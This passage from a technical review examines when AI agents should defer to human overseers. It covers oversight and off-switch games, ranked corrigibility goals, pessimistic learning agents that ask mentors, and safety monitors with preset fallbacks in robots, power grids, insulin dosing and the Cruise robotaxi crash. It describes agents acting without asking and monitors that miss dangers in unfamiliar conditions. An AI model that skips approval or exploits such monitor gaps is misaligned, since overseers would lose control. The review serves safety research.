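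Simply handing over the decision also wastes what the agent knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a paper on learning when to seek human feedback, illustrates this with a task where a machine sees one clue, a human expert sees another, and the right answer depends on both. A system that always picks whichever of the two is right still makes mistakes, because sometimes both are wrong, but one that combines the clues can be right every time. An agent that asks for help should therefore pass on its evidence along with the question.

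Being asked can itself be evidence for the human. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. The average payoff from going ahead is −840 if the shelf is unsafe and +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks the shelf has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot continue. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the robot expects her to say yes, it has no reason to ask, so it goes ahead and the stack falls.

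If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she will treat the question as a warning and stop the robot. The robot is also unsure of her priorities, but asking is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 12% chance that she would want the action stopped. The robot's sensors and the operator's judgement are the same in both versions. Engineers at a plant therefore need to know under what conditions the agent asks. If it asks about everything, they can learn little about the danger from a question.

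### Ranking deference above the task

In all these models, the agent defers because it calculates that deferring is worthwhile, so a bad estimate can lead it not to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and makes learned rewards, rather than uncertainty, the reason to defer. The agent learns to ask when risks are high and to act alone when doing so is safe. But it still has to recognise a high risk, which may be difficult in a new kind of emergency.

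In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes that deference shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate of the danger. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Waiting for the human scores +1 on the first goal, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. The agent adds up its scores with weights so far apart that success on lower goals can never make up for failing to defer.

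Nayebi proves that if deference is weighted heavily enough against the agent's other goals, the best policy in a single round is always to wait when waiting is possible. This holds however sure the agent is that it knows better, however error-prone the human is and whoever has more information. For example, if the task's value can range from −20 to 20, it is enough to give deference a weight of 83, truthfulness 42, avoiding irreversible effects 41 and the task 1, with the weight for the off switch between 42 and 83. Waiting then scores 166 more than acting alone on deference, while acting alone can gain at most 84 + 41 + 40 = 165 on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task combined.

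A real agent would have to learn these goals and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, and shows that the probability of failure is at most C × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned goals). With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so the probability of failure is at most 2.3% if the combined error is 0.01, but an error of 0.5 gives no guarantee. Designers can lower C by widening the gaps between the weights, but they also need to know how large the errors are in the situations where the agent will work.

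A guarantee that the agent will defer doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, he assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever her evidence favours it.

He also assumes that the human always replies with either a yes or a shutdown, but in an emergency she may not reply at all. If the plant's agent needs approval to stop the plant and the engineer is away, waiting has an expected loss of 20p + 0.1. At p = 50% that is 10.1, compared with 1 for stopping. The agent will wait even if it is 99% sure of a failure, because the weights are meant to keep its estimate from changing what it does. Designers could set a deadline after which the agent can no longer wait, but they would then have to decide what it should do instead.

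Benavoli and colleagues give absolute priority only to an instruction to shut down. If the human gives that instruction, no benefit to the task can outweigh it. If she says nothing, the agent carries on with its work. Carey's hard-coded shutdown is similar. Such a rule is much less of a problem when nobody replies, because the agent can still act. But it doesn't protect against an overconfident agent that does damage before anyone can intervene.

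Supporters of Nayebi's stronger ranking can reply that an agent's belief that there is no time to ask is also an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose the agent thinks that p is 50% and d is 0.9, so it wants to stop the plant without asking. If it is right, making it wait raises the expected loss from 1 to 9.15. If p is actually 1% and d is 0.1, making it wait lowers the expected loss to about 0.13. So for this plant, always waiting is better only if the second case is more than about nine times as common as the first.

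The comparison changes if the agent's action is dangerous. Suppose a hospital depends on the plant and stopping it would cause a loss of 12. Waiting then has an expected loss of 9.7 if the urgency is real and about 0.2 if it is false, so it is better than stopping in both cases. Making an agent wait for permission does more harm when the action is mild than when it is drastic. Overseers could therefore require approval for drastic actions and approve a mild one in advance for the agent to take when nobody answers.

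## Learning agents that assume the worst and ask a mentor

So far, the agent has started with a model, right or wrong, of the plant and the engineer. An agent that begins with little or no such knowledge can acquire it through reinforcement learning. At each step, it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. It looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the usual goal as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

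Most of these agents learn by trying actions and seeing what happens, which works only if they can recover from their errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by choosing, and it can't undo a wrong choice, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

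Many guarantees in learning theory avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that someone resets the agent after each trial, or that it can always return to an earlier state. Others judge the agent only from the state it has reached, so an agent trapped in a terrible state counts as a success because nothing it does there could improve matters. These guarantees don't help an agent that controls a plant. The agent has to avoid some actions without ever trying them, either by assuming the worst about them or by asking a mentor, which is a human or trusted policy that can choose the action.

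### Assuming the worst at every step

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied agents that don't know these probabilities exactly. They gave each state s and action a a set of possible probabilities, P(s, a), and applied the worst-case rule at every step:

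V(s) = max over a of [min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)(r(s, a, s′) + V(s′))]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and s′ is the next state. The agent works backwards from the last step, each time choosing the action whose worst-case total of immediate reward and later value is highest.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), build the sets from past observations, calculating a region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that with suitable sets the robust calculation takes hardly more computing than the ordinary one. In their route-planning example, the robust calculation gave a much better worst-case travel time even when the amount of uncertainty was only a crude guess.

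These calculations are fast because they treat the worst case in each state separately, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a game against "nature", which picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most. Under the strictest form of rectangularity, nature's pick for one state-action pair doesn't limit its pick for any other pair.

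Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. Suppose the plant has one warning on a hot day and one on a cold day. Its engineers know that 6% of warnings are real in one kind of weather and 2% in the other, but not which is which. Either way, continuing through both warnings has an expected loss of 20 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.6, compared with 2 for stopping twice. With rectangularity, the agent assumes the worst case for each day separately, which is 6% on both. Continuing then seems to lose 1.2 each time, compared with 1 for stopping, so the agent stops twice. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that allowing arbitrary links between states makes the problem intractable, and presents a restricted kind of link that computers can handle efficiently.

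Cohen and Hutter, whose own agent appears below, raise the more basic objection that robust methods of this kind need roughly correct probabilities for every state, which an agent could get only by observing the failures it is meant to avoid.

### Pessimism when learning from records

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by learning only from a fixed record of past decisions. But some actions will be rare in the record, and the agent will tend to choose those whose values it overestimates by chance, a problem called the optimizer's curse.

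*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy of subtracting a penalty from each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang analysed such a method in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Suppose a plant's records contain 1,000 uses of one repair, with an average value of 0.80, and four uses of another, with an average of 0.90. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of uses, the adjusted values are about 0.77 and 0.40, so the agent chooses the familiar repair.

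Pessimism also reduces how much the record has to cover. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the guarantees for ordinary methods require data on every policy the agent might consider. A pessimistic agent can compete with any single policy that the record covers well. If the record shows good operators at work, the agent can do nearly as well as they did, even without data on reckless policies.

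Some researchers think this caution goes too far. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that pessimism may make agents worse at handling situations outside their data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a Bayesian approach that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

In an emergency, the penalty can also discourage the right action. If a plant's operators nearly always carried on after a warning, the record will contain few shutdowns, so shutting down will get a larger penalty than carrying on. If the state is unlike any in the record, every action gets a large penalty and the agent has little basis for choosing.

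### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that combines pessimism with asking a mentor. It doesn't need a list of states. Instead, it considers many world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent does the following:

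1. It updates the probability of each world-model using Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until their total exceeds a chosen share, β.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case among those models. The value of that worst case is Y.
4. It draws a world-model at random, according to the probabilities, and does the same for a model of how the mentor behaves. It then calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
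5. It asks the mentor to choose if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 3.

The policy in step 3 maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over all the models ν the agent kept, where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the plant's agent has three world-models for a warning. Rewards in this theory run from 0 to 1, so let the reward be 1 − loss/20. Stopping then gives a reward of 0.95, and an uncontrolled failure gives 0.

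| World-model | Probability of the model | Chance of a real failure | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 70% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Worn pump | 25% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pump breaking up | 5% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.95 |

If β is 90%, the agent keeps the first two models, whose probabilities total 95%. Continuing is worth at least 0.96 in both, so the agent continues. If β is 96%, it has to keep all three. Continuing is then worth only 0.70 in the worst case, so the agent stops. A Bayesian agent would average the three models, get a 3.2% chance of failure and continue, because that is below the 5% threshold.

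With β at 96%, Y is 0.95. Suppose the agent draws the faulty-sensor model and a mentor who would continue, so X is 0.99. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent has a 0.04/2, or 2%, chance of asking. If it draws the breaking pump and the same mentor, X is 0.70 and it doesn't ask. These requests let the agent discover that it is being too cautious, not get help when it is in danger. The agent is certain to ask only when Y is zero, which means each policy is worth nothing in at least one of the models it kept.

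### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. If such an event happens, the mentor will probably have chosen the action that caused it.

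The proof of this second result uses an imaginary world-model, called the disaster model here. For any event that people might fear, such as a meltdown, the disaster model makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event therefore can't distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the disaster model. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

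Let w be the probability that the agent gives the disaster model at the start. The chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least:

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%. Putting the mentor in control at first can help, because it raises the probability of both the true model and the disaster model.

Designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, which is a major advantage when nobody can list every possible disaster. The mentor doesn't have to recognise disasters either, as long as the mentor's actions avoid them. An overseer who watches the agent and blocks bad actions has a harder job, because a dangerous plan may look harmless until it is too late.

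*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a similar idea to agents that must stay close to a human's behaviour. A pessimistic imitator follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only actions it is confident the human would never take. Sometimes no action satisfies the pessimistic principle, so the agent has to ask for help.

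Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's models and some model to be able to detect the event in question. A set of models large enough to make this plausible is far too large for any computer to handle. The performance results also don't establish how long the agent needs to match its mentor.

All three models in the table treat stopping as safe, but a larger set would also include a model in which stopping leads to disaster. In a new emergency, if nobody has seen the current readings before, both continuing and stopping would be unprecedented. An agent pessimistic enough to guard against both would find that every option has a worst-case value of zero, so it would have to ask the mentor. The theory doesn't say what to do if the mentor doesn't answer.

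### Later versions of the agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar results with a simpler agent. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a lot.

Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 from its usual policy. It will switch to a new plan that would normally earn a reward of 1 only if it thinks the chance of getting −1,000 forever is below about 0.01%. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best policy has an expected value of −1 or less. If the usual policy is the best one, this happens once the chance of disaster reaches about 0.19%.

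The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. The 2020 results included no such rate and covered only one mentor.

This agent still relies on its predictions to decide when to hand over. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal Bayesian one, as it would have to in practice. A predictor can be accurate on average and still do badly in situations that were rare in training, and a planning agent tends to seek out situations where its predictions are too favourable. If a situation came up in one of every 10,000 training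 runs, the guaranteed limit on prediction error there is 10,000 times higher than the limit across all training runs. Suwandi proves that this increase is unavoidable. Designers can make the agent hand over earlier to allow for prediction errors, but the safety margin may have to be very large in the situations that matter most.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian calculations altogether. Their agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff from an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

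R = μ₁(mentor) × … × μ_T(mentor) − μ₁(agent) × … × μ_T(agent)

Here μ_t is the payoff at step t. Learning theorists usually add payoffs and try to make the average error small, which isn't enough when a single error is fatal. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has an excellent average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is about 0.0045%. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

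The paper's negative result is that, in general, an agent that does not keep asking for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. More precisely, if the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent never does.

To see why, suppose each situation is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a sensor reading, with every value equally likely. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, the right action is either to stop or to continue, and knowing which is right in one section doesn't help predict which is right in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

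An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections, and it will guess wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the right action in every section would face no risk.

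### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The positive result rests on two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, if the agent knows that the engineer stops the plant above some temperature and continues below it, it has only one number to find, not 10,000 separate answers. The other assumption is local generalization, which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

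|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In this formula, x and x′ are two situations, and L is a constant that limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. If L is 0.01 per degree, using the engineer's answer from a day 3 degrees cooler raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 3 percentage points.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to pick a policy, which proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action, and if even that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep its weights accurate. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the comparison with earlier cases limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the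 total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, falls towards zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

This agent ignores its own confidence when deciding whether to ask, unlike the agents that calculate the benefit of asking. Suppose the plant's agent proposes to continue on a 42-degree day, but the hottest day on which the engineer told it to continue was 30 degrees. If its limit is 3 degrees above that day, it asks the engineer, even if it is 99% sure that the plant is safe. An equally overconfident agent in the off-switch game would have acted without asking.

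The weak point is how the agent measures the distance between cases. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps above 3 mm, the agent must treat the two spots as very different. It doesn't need to know why, but it must reliably recognise unfamiliar cases, which remains an unsolved problem. At Three Mile Island, an agent that compared gauge readings could have missed the most important difference from a normal day, the low water over the core.

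### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. This leaves out the harm a bad action may do by leading to worse situations later. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into Hell on its first step while the mentor reaches Heaven, the difference in reward on every later step counts against the agent.

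The proof builds up the result in three stages:

- It starts with a standard method that learns from the right answer at every step, and converts it into one that needs the answer only at some steps.
- It adds the familiarity check, so that the agent avoids catastrophe.
- It shows that an agent with this general ability to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because its actions lead to nearly the same states.

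As a result, the agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T. Earlier results of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

An agent can still ask very often even if its number of questions grows more slowly than T. The limit on questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, for a million steps this allows about 32,000 questions if n is 1, about 530,000 if n is 10 and about 930,000 if n is 100. An agent running a plant with hundreds of sensors could need a mentor almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a starting set of data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

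### Using these results in an emergency

The guarantee that requests for help will die out is less useful for emergencies than it sounds. If one step in 10,000 brings a new kind of emergency, an agent could ask for help every time and still ask on only 0.01% of steps. The engineer may therefore have to be ready to answer a question after months without one.

These theories also assume that the mentor answers at once. In the cooling example with p at 20%, asking is worse than stopping once the chance of damage before the answer exceeds about 18%, but an agent that always asks in unfamiliar situations would ask anyway. The agent would need to know how quickly people answer and have a fallback for when they don't. Later sections cover both.

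An agent that learns from a mentor also learns the mentor's mistakes. The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, and a new emergency may be as unfamiliar to the engineer as it is to the agent. The operators at Three Mile Island would have told an agent to cut back the emergency cooling water. However, these theories assume that the mentor sees nothing the agent can't. A real engineer can go and look at the pump, which makes asking more valuable than the theories suggest.

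Emergencies leave little time to ask a mentor, but the agent could ask its questions in advance. Engineers could decide what to do in many simulated emergencies, with time to check their answers, and the agent could store those decisions as known cases. In a real emergency, it could follow the stored answer if a similar case existed and call for help if none did. This would work only if the simulations resembled the real emergency in the ways that matter, and if the agent could tell when they didn't.

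## Falling back on a safe action chosen in advance

The simplest way to prepare for an emergency is to choose a single safe action in advance. Engineers test this fallback while they have plenty of time and add a monitor, a program that checks the agent's situation or its proposed actions and switches to the fallback when something looks wrong. Nobody then has to work out a new response during the emergency. The Three Mile Island accident partly supports this approach, because the emergency cooling came on automatically before the staff cut it back.

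*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a standard form of this idea, the Simplex architecture. An unverified advanced controller runs the system, and a certified backup takes over when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. Engineers can concentrate on the monitor and the backup because they don't have to verify the advanced controller, which may be a neural network too complex to check. The system can then stay safe even if the advanced controller is wrong in ways nobody foresaw, provided that the monitor detects the danger in time and the backup still works from the state the system has reached.

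In the cooling example, the natural fallback is to stop the plant. Stopping doesn't depend on the engineer, so it still works when she is away or slow to answer.

### Separate limits for risk and uncertainty

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a monitor built for a robot arm that learns by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. A task policy, which is still learning, proposes each movement, and a neural network called the safety critic evaluates the proposal before the arm moves. If the critic flags a problem, a recovery policy controls the arm until the task policy's proposals are acceptable again.

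Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy beforehand, on 200 demonstrations in which people steered the robot arm by remote control from the edge of failure back to safety. They didn't let the policy learn by trial and error, because it operates close to failure, where a wrong move could break something.

For each proposed movement, the critic produces four numbers, m, ν, α and β, which give two results:

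risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

The risk is the estimated chance that the movement will lead to a violation, such as pressing too hard, with later violations counting for less. The uncertainty is high when the critic has little evidence for that estimate. ν is the strength of the evidence behind m, while α and β describe how much the outcomes vary. Training penalises each error in proportion to 2ν + α, so a wrong estimate is penalised more when the claimed evidence for it is strong.

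The recovery policy takes over if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45. Suppose m is −2, so the risk is about 0.12. If ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the movement goes ahead. If ν is 0.5 instead, the uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over, although the estimated risk is the same. Shithil and Liu set both limits before the arm began learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and did not change them afterwards.

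In three-hour sessions on the real arm, unsafe events averaged 15 with both limits, 32 when the same critic used only the risk limit, and 56 with no recovery policy. The arm also learned the task better with both limits, succeeding in 83% of its final attempts, compared with 66% with the risk limit alone. On two simulated tasks, adding the uncertainty limit reduced unsafe events by 34% and 14%.

In a single choice, only the average probability matters, so an uncertainty limit helps only if the agent's risk estimates tend to be too low when the evidence is weak. This seems to have been true for the robot arm. Suppose the plant's agent reports a 2% risk for every warning, but 8% of the warnings with weak evidence are real. If the agent can't ask the engineer, stopping at those warnings reduces the expected loss from 1.6 to 1. If only 2% of them are real, stopping increases the expected loss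 from 0.4 to 1.

### How often to switch

A monitor works worst in unfamiliar conditions, where engineers need it most. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the layout of the cables, the critic flagged 57% of the unsafe USB runs, down from 82% in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar versions of a simulated task that involved fitting a nut onto a peg, it flagged only 48%. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee of safety.

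Designers can catch more dangers by lowering the limits, but the fallback then takes over more often. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, measures this trade-off for a learned controller that runs a simulated local electricity network. Several neural networks predict the results of each action, and the disagreement between their predictions serves as the uncertainty score. If the score is too high, control passes to a conventional optimisation program that works from the network's known physical limits. Zhang sets the limit in four steps:

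1. Run the learned controller on simulated stress cases that it didn't see in training, such as surges in demand.
2. Keep the cases where it does much worse than a reference controller.
3. Choose what share of these bad cases the monitor may miss.
4. Set the limit so that this share of them has scores below it.

With 100 bad cases and a tolerance of 10%, for example, the limit would be just above the ten lowest scores. In tests on new cases with a 10% tolerance, the fallback took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the learned controller's excess penalties for problems such as overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. With a 20% tolerance, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess.

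The more cautious limit left the learned controller in charge only about a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable in conditions as unusual as these, but a plant that spent most of its time on the fallback would gain little from a learned controller. The tolerance is also exact only for the cases Zhang used to set the limit, so a new kind of emergency could produce more misses.

Zhang's results also show that an unfamiliar case isn't necessarily dangerous. Four standard methods for detecting unusual data recognised unfamiliar cases about as well as the disagreement score did, but their scores barely predicted how badly the controller would do in them (correlations between −0.22 and 0.11). The disagreement score had correlations of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with excess penalties. A monitor that only looks for unusual readings could therefore stop a plant for many harmless oddities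 and be no more likely to stop it for dangerous ones.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

Switching to the fallback is useless if it happens too late, as when a car hasn't hit anything yet but is going too fast to stop before it does. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses this problem for a four-legged robot that has to walk between obstacles. Before each command, a program simulates what would happen if the robot began to stop now. It checks the clearance in 120 directions at 20 future moments, and whether the robot would end up safely at rest. If a proposed command would use up the room needed for stopping, the program changes the command just enough to preserve that room. The calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

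Cinun and Hu tested the robot in three simulated layouts that were increasingly unlike those used in training. It reached its goal in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of runs, compared with 69.0%, 48.4% and 33.8% for a similar method that checked only the robot's current safety. On two real courses, it succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs with the stopping test, and 56.7% and 16.7% without it. Looking ahead helped a great deal, but in the least familiar layout 38.6% of runs still ended in a collision or a fall. The obstacles also stood still, and Cinun and Hu leave moving ones to future work.

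An agent running the plant could apply the same test on ordinary days by refusing any increase in output that would leave too little time for a shutdown. The fallback would then be more likely to be available when an emergency begins.

Malaniya and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, but for a narrower aim. They start with a fallback that reliably brings a system to a goal and keeps it there, such as holding a pendulum upright. Their program lets a learned policy act only when its estimate of future reward exceeds the previous best by a fixed amount, or when a random draw allows it, which becomes less likely at every step. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

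The estimate has an upper limit, so it can exceed its previous best only a finite number of times. If it starts at −100, can't exceed 0 and must improve by 5 each time, it can do so at most 20 times. If the chance of the random draw starts at 50% and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the draws add at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 steps on average. After that the fallback has permanent control, so the system reaches its goal as reliably as it would under the fallback alone.

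This proof holds even if the learned policy's estimates are badly wrong, which is what an agent with doubtful estimates needs. But it covers only where the system ends up. Malaniya and colleagues point out that their method doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits along the way. A plant could return to its normal temperature after reaching one that damaged it. The proof also assumes that the fallback works from every starting state, including any that the learned policy might lead to.

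### Fallbacks that do harm

A fallback can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that learn to move while a recovery controller takes over whenever they stray too far from a normal posture. With poor recovery controllers, a two-legged robot had roughly three times as many falls as with none, and it failed to learn its task.

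A cautious monitor can make an unreliable fallback more harmful, because it often triggers the fallback when nothing would have gone wrong. Suppose a monitor triggers a recovery controller 1,000 times, and 100 of those cases would otherwise have ended in a fall. A controller that fails 3% of the time reduces the number of falls from 100 to 30, but one that fails 30% of the time increases it to 300.

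A learning robot can fall more often with a recovery controller than without one, even if the controller usually works. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the controller failed in 8.7% of interventions in one run. Adapted versions of two earlier training methods that relied on it had about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, compared with about 38,000 for ordinary training without it. Robots trained with those two methods never learned to avoid states where recovery often failed, so they kept returning to them. Daneshmand and colleagues had the robot imitate the recovery controller only when the recovery succeeded, which reduced the number of falls to 866, a factor of 43 below ordinary training. However, training the recovery controller had involved another 17,723 falls. If those are included, their method had about half as many falls as ordinary training.

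Daneshmand and colleagues advise engineers to test a recovery controller before relying on it, by starting it in states that would otherwise end in a fall and counting how many falls it prevents. The controller's training score was a poor predictor of that number. Suppose one in ten shutdowns at the plant goes wrong and causes a loss of 20 instead of 1. The expected loss from stopping is then 2.9, so the threshold for stopping rises from 5% to 14.5%.

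A fallback may also work for the cases its designers had in mind and fail for others. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight methods for training controllers to respect safety limits. The controllers recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each controller learned from a single patient and then advised new ones. Seven of the eight methods kept the training patients' blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80% of the time. None of the seven reached 80% with new patients, and their figures fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth method did badly with both training and new patients.

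These results support using a monitor that keeps working after training. Kwon and colleagues tried two such monitors. The first used a model that adapted to the patient's recent readings to predict their blood sugar after each proposed action, and it steered the controller away from actions that looked dangerous. For patients with type 2 diabetes and insulin pumps, it raised the share of time spent in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points for two of the methods.

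The second monitor followed fixed rules, modelled on a safety feature of real insulin pumps, and often left patients worse off than having no monitor. It responded to high blood sugar with so much insulin that the level fell too low. The rules then required food, and the level rose too far again. Each correction was sensible on its own, but its effects triggered the next one. The fixed rules did better than the forecasting monitor only when the underlying controller was very poor, because the forecasting monitor mainly chose among the controller's proposals. An unreported meal could also make the forecasts wrong.

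### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The pullover was a fallback that engineers had chosen in advance. According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, the software was designed to respond to a collision by either staying put or moving out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car seemed to have hit, how hard, and where on the car's body. The software classified this crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over. That response makes sense after a light scrape with another vehicle, because a car stopped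 in a traffic lane can cause a second crash.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

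The taxi carried out its preset response much as its designers intended, but it had misjudged what had happened. A fallback removes the need to devise an action during the emergency, but the monitor still has to decide whether to use it, and if there are several fallbacks, something has to select the one that fits. An uncertainty limit like SEVI's would have helped the taxi only if the software had detected that its classification was doubtful.

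Choosing a fallback also requires a probability threshold. Suppose that blocking a lane for a few minutes is a loss of 1 and dragging a person is a loss of 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. If the car instead chose the response for the most likely type of collision, it would pull over even if that chance were 10%. Staying put also allows the car to pull over a few minutes later, once a person has looked at the camera images.

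Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was in the same situation. Without the change, Cruise estimated, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers could test a fallback on the road for years without encountering a case this rare.

### When standing still is safe

Engineers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a fallback should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when a journey can't or shouldn't continue. The name is misleading because the remaining risk depends on where the car stops and what is around or beneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that aiming for a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in situations as complex as the San Francisco crash, and criticises Cruise for automating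 too much of what its cars did after a collision.

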